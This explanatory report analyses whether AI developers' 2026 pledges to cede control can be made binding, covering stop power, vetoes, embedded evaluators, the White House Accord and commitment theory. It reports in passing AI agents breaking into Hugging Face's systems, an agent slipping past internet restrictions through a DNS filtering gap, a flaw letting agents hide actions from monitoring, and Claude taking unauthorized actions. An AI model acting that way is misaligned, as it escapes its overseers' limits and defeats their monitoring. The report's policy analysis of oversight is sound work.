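# Whether AI developers' pledges to cede control can be made binding and verifiable

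## What developers have promised to hand over

AI developers are the companies that train and run the most capable artificial intelligence models, the best known being Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Since 2018, several of them have promised to let someone outside the company inspect, restrain or stop their systems. The concern behind these promises is that a few private firms are building systems that some of their own staff consider dangerous, and that those firms decide for themselves when to go ahead. A promise to cede control changes this only if an outsider's decision takes effect even when the developer objects.

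### What a model is, and who can stop one

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called *weights*. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's output. Anyone with a usable copy of the file and enough computers can run the model. Copying the file leaves the developer's original intact, and the copy works exactly as well.

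*Deployment* means putting a model to use. The public mostly sees deployment to customers, through a chatbot or a paid connection to other firms' software. Developers also deploy models internally, where staff use them to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, often before any customer has access. A promise about "release" may not cover this internal use, which is where some of the trouble in 2026 began. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was still evaluating the agents.

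Ordinarily, only the developer can stop a model. It holds the weights, controls the computing accounts used to run them, and employs the people who can end a process. A cloud company that owns the data centre could cut the power, and a court or government could order a halt if a law gave it grounds, but they do not take part in the routine decision. Once a developer has published its weights for download, it cannot recall them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, noted that the leading companies could in theory slow their own progress at any time. Competition, profit and a White House anxious about China all discourage them from doing so.

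### Three things a developer could cede

The first is a capability, meaning the weights or the computing power needed to run them. Giving an outside body (the person or institution meant to receive control) a copy of the weights lets that body run the model, but the developer can still run it too. To transfer control, the developer must give something up, such as the chips or its only means of decrypting the weights.

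A developer could instead hand over a shutdown switch, the power to halt something already running, such as a training run, a customer-facing service or a group of agents working on a task. The weights survive a shutdown, so the developer can be back in operation within the hour unless restarting also needs the outside body's consent.

Another kind of pledge gives an outside body a veto over training or releasing a model, so the developer may not start either until that body agrees. The veto can exist entirely on paper, leaving the developer's engineers physically able to go ahead without that agreement.

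A council that can veto public releases may be unable to halt an agent that is misbehaving inside the company, and a body that can shut systems down may not be told when a new training run begins. Most of what developers promised in 2026 was inspection, which is easy to mistake for control. The right to read every document does not include the power to stop anything. Inspection may still be very valuable, since nobody can sensibly decide what to shut down without knowing what is running.

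A pledge also needs a *trigger*, the condition under which the outside body's power applies, and someone to decide that the condition is met.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made the oldest and, on its face, most generous of these pledges in its charter, which it published in April 2018, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It added that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

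On a generous reading, this hands over a lot, since assisting a rival could mean lending it staff, chips or even weights. But the recipient is an unnamed competitor that may never appear, and the trigger depends on judgements about the rival's values and its chances of success. The charter names no one to make these judgements, so they fall to OpenAI. The company also left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" that it would have to negotiate at the time. A rival could plausibly argue today that it qualifies, but there is no independent body to hear its case.

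The clause also does not require OpenAI to switch anything off. Euronews (2026) paraphrased it as a commitment to put a stop to the company's own models, which is stronger than the text, because a firm can stop competing and keep its models running.

OpenAI once had an agreement with Microsoft under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived. The clause, which Willison traced, appears to have ended in April 2026. While it lasted, Microsoft had a strong reason to contest any declaration that AGI had arrived. No one has a similar commercial stake in the promise to stop and assist.

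In the same month, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, restated the company's principles in *Our principles* (2026) but did not include the pledge to step aside for a safer rival. In the closest passage, he expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds further. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why the principles change. The charter, which contains the pledge, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026.

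### September 2026

Anthropic once pledged to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. It had removed that pledge by September 2026, as The Straits Times noted in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The pledge would not have given control to anyone outside the company, because Anthropic itself would have judged whether it had failed and then stopped its own work. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government should have the power to intervene in the deployment of dangerous systems, but this was a proposal for legislation, not a promise by the company.

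The next round of promises followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the second week of September he left Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months and, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, left before any of his shares vested. He told his interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that the pressure to win would make a company cut corners later.

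Coxon argued that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had persuaded themselves that they must stay in the race because a less careful rival would go ahead anyway. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not decide on in its internal channels, according to NDTV Profit's *'Gambling With Our Lives'*. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make models pursue what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%.

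On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He set out three steps. First, each leading developer would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with "ongoing, employee-like access". Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Only the first step was a pledge: "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now."

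Amodei gave the evaluators three tasks. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops. This is a serious offer for checking on a company, and because the access is continuous, there is no dispute over what should trigger it. But the tasks don't include the power to stop a training run or a release. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's employees, but those supervisors work for agencies that can give the bank orders.

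In the essay, Amodei wrote that pacing means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that third-party evaluators confirm this. He did not promise that releases would wait for this confirmation, which would give the evaluators a veto, although his definition could be read that way. He also stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

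Altman replied on social media that embedded evaluators were "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to the Guardian report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. OpenAI thus promised inspection too, with details to follow soon. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman had also hinted in an interview at a joint safety pact among the leading companies, though it was unclear how anyone would monitor them. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under that approach, a developer would restrain its releases but continue training and internal deployment.

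Anthropic began to carry out its pledge within weeks. On October 15 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started to receive the promised access. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five requirements: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He described Anthropic's own measures as voluntary first steps that it hoped to formalise over time. He also called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, arguing that it is possible to build AI safely, but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This pledge to stop takes effect only if the developer's own belief changes.

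### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The name comes from an executive order of the same day that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). It does not mean that the Accord covers only machines far beyond human ability.

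Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names several people who attended the meeting but did not sign: Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and two executives of the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon own many of the data centres on which other companies' models run, so the Accord leaves out two firms that may be able to shut those models off.

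The text of the Accord fills about a page. Its operative part, which The Western Journal quoted at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, consists of four "layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
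2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether those same controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of these people, oversees the work and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

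The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required it.

The Accord is voluntary, creates no new regulatory requirement, and carries no penalty for a company that does none of this. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The lack of new regulation was deliberate. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, described the vice president's remarks that day as a defence of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was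 only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks was more positive, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Suppose that a week before a launch, the external auditor finds that a developer's test agents can escape onto the internet and reports this to the board committee. The committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem. It may well tell management to delay the launch, but it could also accept a fix afterward. That decision belongs to a part of the company. The auditor has no power to delay the launch, and the Accord gives the White House none either. The developer also largely sets the standard for the audit, since the auditor checks whether controls work "as intended" and the signatories have not yet agreed on what the controls should do. Business Standard pointed out that the Accord includes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method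 of testing.

The Accord gives no outsider the power to stop a release, and it does not transfer weights, computing power or a shutdown switch to anyone. An honest audit could still change the outcome, because directors who have read a bad report will find it harder to plead ignorance, and some will act on it.

The companies later agreed to dates at a December 3 meeting with a White House task force on AI, which had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Musk's SpaceX attended, though xAI had been the signatory. According to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed that by December 31, 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have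 minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. This last commitment has the softest wording, yet it concerns the only layer with authority over management. Reuters reported no consequence for missing a date, and as of December 5 none of the dates has passed.

### The example pledge

No developer agreed in any of these promises to let an outsider halt a model against the developer's wishes. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's agreement with state attorneys general work through the companies' own structures and raise separate questions. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he has not named its members or described its powers.

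A developer could go further and promise, "We will give an independent safety council the power to stop our models." This hypothetical pledge is the kind that Coxon's complaint seems to call for, and this report will use it as a running example, the *example pledge*. It sounds much stronger than the Accord, but whether it is depends on details it leaves open. The council's "power" might be limited to writing to the chief executive. "Stop" might mean blocking a release or shutting down a system already in use. "Our models" might or might not include those used only by the company's staff. The developer might also appoint the council's members, pay them, and dismiss them for decisions it dislikes.

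For both this example pledge and real ones, the legal and technical question is when a promise transfers control rather than only stating an intention. The example pledge, as worded, is neither binding nor verifiable. A pledge is *binding* if the developer would find it difficult or impossible to escape once it wanted to, and *verifiable* if outsiders can check it without relying on the developer's word.

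## What counts as a transfer of control

A *transfer of control* is a change after which the outside body's decision takes effect even if the developer objects. A pledge that leaves the developer's legal and practical power unchanged is *declaratory*, even if it is sincere. An advisory panel and a panel with a veto look the same while the developer agrees with them, so the test has to involve a disagreement. For example, if the outside body orders a model shut down and the chief executive objects, control has been transferred only if the model is shut down anyway.

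### A scale of control

At the bottom of the scale, the developer keeps the outside body *informed*. The body learns things it could not otherwise have known, and may be free to publish them. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research were in this position when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. The auditors in the White House Accord are also on this step.

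If the developer must *consult* the body, the body can also give its views before the developer decides. OpenAI has a similar arrangement internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". If outsiders took the group's place, OpenAI would have to hear their recommendations but could reject them and launch immediately.

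A body with the power to *delay* can change what happens against the developer's wishes, so this is the lowest step that transfers any control. The body controls only timing, but timing can matter a great deal. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He has also urged Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Still, a developer that disagrees with the body only has to wait, and it can prepare the launch in the meantime.

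A *veto*, unlike a delay, has no end date, so the developer must either persuade the body or change its own plan. If the body never reads the file, the launch goes ahead under a power of delay but not under a veto.

A body that consents to a launch may later find that the model behaves differently with real customers. *Stop power*, the kind that a shutdown switch gives, lets the body act on what it has learned since the launch. This power can also be used on systems that nobody submitted for approval.

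With *sole custody*, the outside body holds the only usable copy of the weights, or the only key that unlocks them. On every lower step, the developer is physically able to disobey and argue about it afterward, but under sole custody it can't run the model without the body's active help. The arrangement is drastic because the model also stops if the body loses the key or can't reach a decision. None of the promises made in September 2026 goes nearly this far.

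Real arrangements don't always follow the order of the scale. A council might have stop power but no veto, or different powers over different matters. Meta's Oversight Board, for instance, issues binding rulings on individual posts but can only advise the company on policy.

### Formal and real authority

An outside body can rank high on this scale on paper and still control very little. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explained how this happens inside firms. They distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions, and attributed the gap between them mainly to unequal information.

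In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (such as a board of directors) has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent (such as the management) can propose one. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Both investigate, and the principal learns the facts with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's favourite project is worth at least something to the principal, so an uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent proposes rather than get nothing.

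Here the outside body is the principal and the developer is the agent. The body decides in a share E of cases. In the remaining 1 − E, the developer decides if it knows the facts, which gives it a share of (1 − E)e. For a part-time council facing the company that built the model, E might be 0.2 and e might be 0.9. The developer would then decide in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases, even though the council has all of the formal authority. The council would decide in 20%, and in the other 8% neither would know enough to make an informed choice.

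Before the transfer, the developer held the right to decide. It would have known the facts and chosen for itself in 90% of cases. It would have taken the council's suggestion only when the council alone knew the facts, in 2% of cases (0.1 × 0.2).

| Whose choice prevails | Developer has the right to decide | Outside body has the right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Outside body's | 2% | 20% |
| Developer's | 90% | 72% |
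| No informed choice | 8% | 8% |

Handing over the formal right therefore moves 18 percentage points of decisions. This is E × e, the probability that both sides know the facts. When only one side knows them, that side gets its way whoever has the formal right. If better access raised E to 0.8, the same legal right would move 72 points. That is a strong argument for embedded evaluators, since what they learn could determine how much a veto is worth. (These figures hold E and e fixed. In the full model each side adjusts to the other, and an agent who expects to lose the argument investigates less.)

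How much the council suffers from approving things blindly depends on how closely its aims match the developer's. Suppose the council's preferred choice is worth 100 to it and the developer's preferred choice is worth 50 to it on average. Before subtracting the effort of investigating, the council can expect 20 + 0.72 × 50, or 56. If the developer's choice is worth 90 to it, the council can expect about 85. A council that trusts a like-minded developer may do tolerably well with little information, but nobody would need to take control away from such a developer.

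For dangerous models, the weakest assumption is that whatever the developer proposes benefits the council, since a launch could be far worse than no launch. Aghion and Tirole discuss a version of this problem in a footnote. If one possible project would harm the principal, she can withhold approval until the agent rules it out with evidence she can check. So an uninformed council can still protect itself, provided it is willing to refuse by default and can verify the developer's evidence. This favours a veto over stop power alone, because a developer that needs permission has to provide the evidence, while one whose system is already running can stay quiet.

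Stopping something already under way also tends to do more harm than refusing to approve it. Aghion and Tirole use the term *contingent delegation* for an arrangement in which the agent may start without approval and the principal may step in later, but at a loss. Suppose a shutdown would do the council 50 units of harm through disrupted services and public anger, and leaving a flawed model running would do either 20 or 200. The council will stop the model only when the harm from leaving it running is 200. If the developer had needed approval beforehand, an informed council could have refused in both cases and avoided the harm of a shutdown.

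In their model, a subordinate who usually gets his way has little to gain from a better-informed superior. He shares what he knows only if the superior's preferred choice would give him, on average, more than a fraction e of the benefit he would get from his own. If e is 0.9, the council's choices would have to be worth, on average, more than 90% as much to the developer as its own before it shared information. A subordinate who keeps the right to decide has no such reason to withhold information, because a better-informed superior can only give him better advice. A developer might therefore tell an advisory council things that it would keep from a council with a veto, so any pledge that grants a veto should also guarantee the council access to information.

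Some ways of weakening a superior need no secrecy. Aghion and Tirole mention overload, urgent decisions, and a rule that several superiors must all agree before they intervene. A developer could grant a ten-member council a veto over thirty models a year, allow it 48 hours to review each, and require a unanimous vote to block a model. The council would hardly ever use this veto, despite its legal force.

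### What the agreement leaves out

No agreement covers every situation, so someone has to decide what happens in those it omits. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) and Hart and John Moore (1990) built a theory of ownership on this point, and Aghion and Tirole take their approach from it. In this theory, owning an asset means having the *residual control rights* over it, which are the rights to make every decision that no contract has assigned to someone else.

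Suppose a developer gives a council a veto over "the public release of new models". A year later, its engineers merge two approved models into one, give an old model ten times as much computing power for each task, and let a single government agency use an unreleased model. It is unclear whether any of these counts as the public release of a new model. Unless the agreement provides otherwise, the developer will decide whether the veto applies, because it owns the weights and controls the computing accounts. The council will have to argue afterward that it should have been asked.

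An agreement that lists few powers can therefore transfer more control than one that lists many. If the developer needs the council's consent for everything the agreement does not expressly leave to the developer, the council has the residual rights, and the developer must foresee and write down every freedom it wants to keep. Developers have good reason to resist this, because nobody can say what the models of 2028 will do, and they would be giving up decisions they can't yet imagine. The same uncertainty makes the residual rights valuable to an outside body, because many of the dangers will be ones that nobody listed.

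### November 2023

A body with formal authority over OpenAI has already used that authority and failed. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. The board had a duty to OpenAI's mission of building AGI that benefits humanity, and no obligation to put investors first. Its six members included the chief executive, Sam Altman; the board's chair, Greg Brockman; and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

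On Friday, November 17, the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive on Sunday night. Within hours, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group.

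On Monday, November 20, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on.

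The board's legal right to remove Altman was never seriously in doubt. In March 2024, OpenAI reported that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the episode and found that the board acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors' decision took legal effect immediately and was reversed after four days.

Lack of information does not fully explain this, because the directors believed they knew enough to act but could not make the staff go along. Aghion and Tirole cite the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that workers accept a boss's instructions only within a certain range, their "area of acceptance". They also note that who prevails may depend on bargaining power and on how much an organisation wants to keep its key people. OpenAI's employees had somewhere else to work, and many also had money at stake in a pending sale of shares. Without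 them, the company could have done very little for the mission the board was protecting.

The case is a limited guide to what would happen if an outside council halted a model. Dismissing a popular chief executive with little public explanation is about the most provocative thing a board can do. Staff who would have resigned over Altman might have accepted a three-week halt to a training run, especially if they shared the worry behind it. A narrow power could therefore be more usable than a sweeping one. Still, a pledge that depends on the developer's employees needs some account of why they would obey the outside body when their managers tell them not to.

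### Pauses that developers impose on themselves

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back their own work. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training in August, after judging that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its policy had committed it to pausing at that threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A wider pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in a training run, which was supposed to have no live internet access, found a gap in the filtering of domain name lookups (which translate web addresses into numerical ones) and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then suspended all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*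 (2026). The suspension was to last "until we have both validated that the gap is resolved" and tested the system further. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1.

After three incidents that it disclosed in July, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. For several weeks it also stopped using its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

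On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He added that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

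None of these pauses transferred control. If OpenAI had decided on September 25 that its fixes were good enough, nobody outside the company could have kept training suspended. Anthropic can likewise start if Amodei decides in December that five weeks are enough. The August pause comes closest to an obligation, since OpenAI had written down the trigger in advance, but OpenAI also judged whether Astra had met it. The restart on October 1 would have involved a transfer only if OpenAI had needed the consent of an outside party such as METR. The Business Times reported that Amodei wants the US government to have the authority to halt development temporarily, and a law granting that authority would be a transfer.

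The pauses may still have made people safer, because repairing a security hole helps no matter who ordered the work. They also weaken one argument against handing over the power to order a halt, which is that no company in this race could survive one. Both companies have now chosen to stop important work and carried on afterward.

A developer can also show restraint without having committed to it. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to halt development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Nine months later it delayed training anyway. The delay reflects well on its judgement in November, but gives outsiders little basis for predicting what it will do next time.

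### A button wired through the developer's staff

Suppose that a developer puts a button in the council's office. When the council presses it, an engineer at the developer gets a message and is supposed to end the job. The contract describes this as a power to stop the developer's models, but the council has that power only if the engineer would end the job even when her manager tells her to wait.

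Such an arrangement can fail even when everyone wants it to work. In the incident of September 20, OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert, Business Standard reported. That delay occurred with no outsider involved. An instruction from a council would have to go through the same staff, and probably through the legal department as well. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since introduced a system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but this doesn't help the council if OpenAI decides when to use it.

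A stop button can transfer control even if someone else has to carry out the order. A judge who orders a factory to close relies on officials to enforce the order and on the owner's fear of punishment. The engineer might likewise obey the council if the law protected her from dismissal for doing so, or if she worked for the cloud company instead of the developer. Without some safeguard of this kind, the council can use its formal stop power only when the developer's management does not object, so control has not been transferred.

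### Questions to ask of any pledge

These cases suggest five questions, and a pledge can fail on any one of them: what the developer cedes, what triggers the transfer, who judges whether the trigger has been met, who carries out the decision, and who can take control back.

The example pledge was "We will give an independent safety council the power to stop our models." On a natural reading, this lets the council stop a model but not veto its restart, so the developer could slightly change a halted model and start it again the same day. The pledge would also need to specify whether a modified copy counts as the same model.

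The example pledge doesn't specify what triggers the council's power. It could be read as letting the council act whenever it likes, which would be a very large transfer of control, but the developer might later argue that the power was only for emergencies. Someone would then have to judge what counts as an emergency. If the developer judges, the council can't act when the two disagree. If the council judges, it needs enough information to recognise an emergency, and the pledge doesn't promise it any.

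The pledge is equally vague about who will carry out the order. By default the developer's own staff would do it, so the council would depend on people who answer to management.

The words "we will give" leave the developer free to take the power back unless something else prevents it. Developers do revise their safety policies, sometimes just as those policies begin to matter. On the same day in August that OpenAI disclosed Astra's cybersecurity risk, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the policy that defined the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There may be good reasons for such a revision, since rules written for weaker models can become outdated. But if the developer can revise the council's powers alone, it can also take them back whenever it wants.

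A version that answers all five questions might read: "The council may halt any training or use of our models, inside or outside the company, whenever a majority of its members judges the risk unacceptable. The companies that run our data centres will carry out its order without asking us. Nothing the council has halted, and no modified copy of it, may restart without the council's consent. We cannot change these terms unless the council agrees." This transfers control on paper, but the council's real authority would still depend on what it can see. If it learned the facts in only one case out of five, most decisions would remain with the developer.

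## Why pledges are broken and what makes them credible

A developer can sign the example pledge in good faith and still have strong reasons to break it later. When it signs, it gives up almost nothing and gains goodwill from staff, customers and regulators. The sacrifice comes when the council orders a halt, perhaps a week before a launch that investors expect, and by then the developer has already had most of the benefit.

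### Time inconsistency

Economists call a plan *time inconsistent* if it is the best one to announce today but will no longer be the best one to carry out when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) sets out the problem and gives building on a flood plain as one example. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. But once houses are standing, dams are worth the money, and the government will build them. People can foresee this, so they build the houses. The government ends up with the outcome it wanted to prevent, even though each of its choices was reasonable.

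This problem arises without anyone lying or having a change of heart, so a more honest chief executive would not solve it. Outsiders who understand the developer's future incentives will discount even a sincere promise from the start.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can make their commitments credible by giving up their own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees the smoke will take its threat to stand and fight seriously. The enemy has to know about it, because a bridge burned in secret doesn't change anyone's expectations. The same reasoning applies to promises. Schelling remarked that companies have a legal "right" to be sued, which is valuable because people will lend to a company, or sign a contract with it, only if they can take it to court. Likewise, a developer that nobody can sue over its pledge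 gives others less reason to rely on it.

### The English crown and its lenders

Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied this idea to a government in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). England's Stuart kings were poor credit risks, and no one could make them keep a promise to do better. They forced subjects to lend, often repaid late, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million he owed to bankers.

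After James II lost his throne in 1688, Parliament replaced him with William and Mary on new terms. The crown could no longer tax or suspend laws without Parliament's consent. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans, and judges later gained protection from dismissal by the king. Many of the government's lenders sat in Parliament or had friends there. North and Weingast also stressed that the threat of removal stood behind these rules, since Parliament's side had removed two kings within 50 years. By giving up power, the crown became able to borrow far more. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest it paid on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s.

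The main objection comes from Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006), who found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, rising with wars and political instability. If the new constitution had made the crown's promises credible, lenders should have accepted lower rates much sooner. The rapid growth in debt suggests that the reforms made lenders more willing to lend, but a government at war will also borrow at very high rates. The safest reading is that the new rules made repayment more likely, but lenders fully trusted them only after watching the government pay its debts for a generation. An AI developer that binds itself in 2026 may also have to wait before others fully trust its pledge.

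### When a developer will keep its word

A developer that cares only about its own interests will keep a pledge if

*pL + R ≥ B*

Here B is what the developer would gain by breaking the pledge, L is the penalty, p is the chance that someone enforces the penalty, and R is what the developer would lose in reputation. B, L and R are in dollars. A developer that also cares about safety for its own sake has a smaller B, because it would lose something it values by breaking the pledge.

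Suppose the council orders a six-week halt, the length of Anthropic's own training delay in November. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic earned revenue of $16.96 billion in the 92 days from July through September. That is about $184 million a day, or $7.7 billion in six weeks. As a first estimate, let B be the whole $7.7 billion.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in in under eight minutes. A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set a fine of $20 million a day. Over six weeks, that would come to $840 million, about 11% of the revenue at stake. If a developer saw a 50% chance of enforcement, the expected fine would be $420 million.

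The full $7.7 billion overstates B, however, because a developer that halts a new model can keep selling access to its old ones, as Anthropic did during its delay. Some customers who wanted the new model will also buy it six weeks later. The figure also leaves out costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on those three months of sales, though a halt would not save all of the costs, because the company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. If the new model would have added 20% to revenue during the six weeks, B is about $1.5 billion before costs.

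| Fine, if enforcement is certain | Reputation loss needed if B is $7.7 billion | Reputation loss needed if B is $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, one violation | $7.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $20 million a day for six weeks | $6.9 billion | $0.7 billion |

Even on the lower estimate, neither fine is enough by itself, so damage to the company's reputation would have to make up the difference, and it might. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic's stock market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November. A fall of 1% would cost shareholders $13 billion, and a scandal over a broken promise could easily cause one. But a halt could also cause one if it made investors think the company was losing its lead, and that would raise B by a similar amount.

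Reputation also has weaknesses that a fine does not. A developer's reputation suffers only if people find out, so a breach inside the company may do it no harm. Reputation matters less to a firm that expects to win the race soon and never need anyone's trust again, and B is likely to be largest at that point. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told a reporter in February 2024 that voluntary governance would work for a while, but that competitive pressure would take over as AI approached human level. A developer can also avoid damage to its reputation by changing the promise before it applies.

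### How Anthropic revised its policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if–then commitments, in September 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place before going further. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for the next stage. Anthropic left ASL-4 largely undefined but promised to define it by the time the company reached ASL-3.

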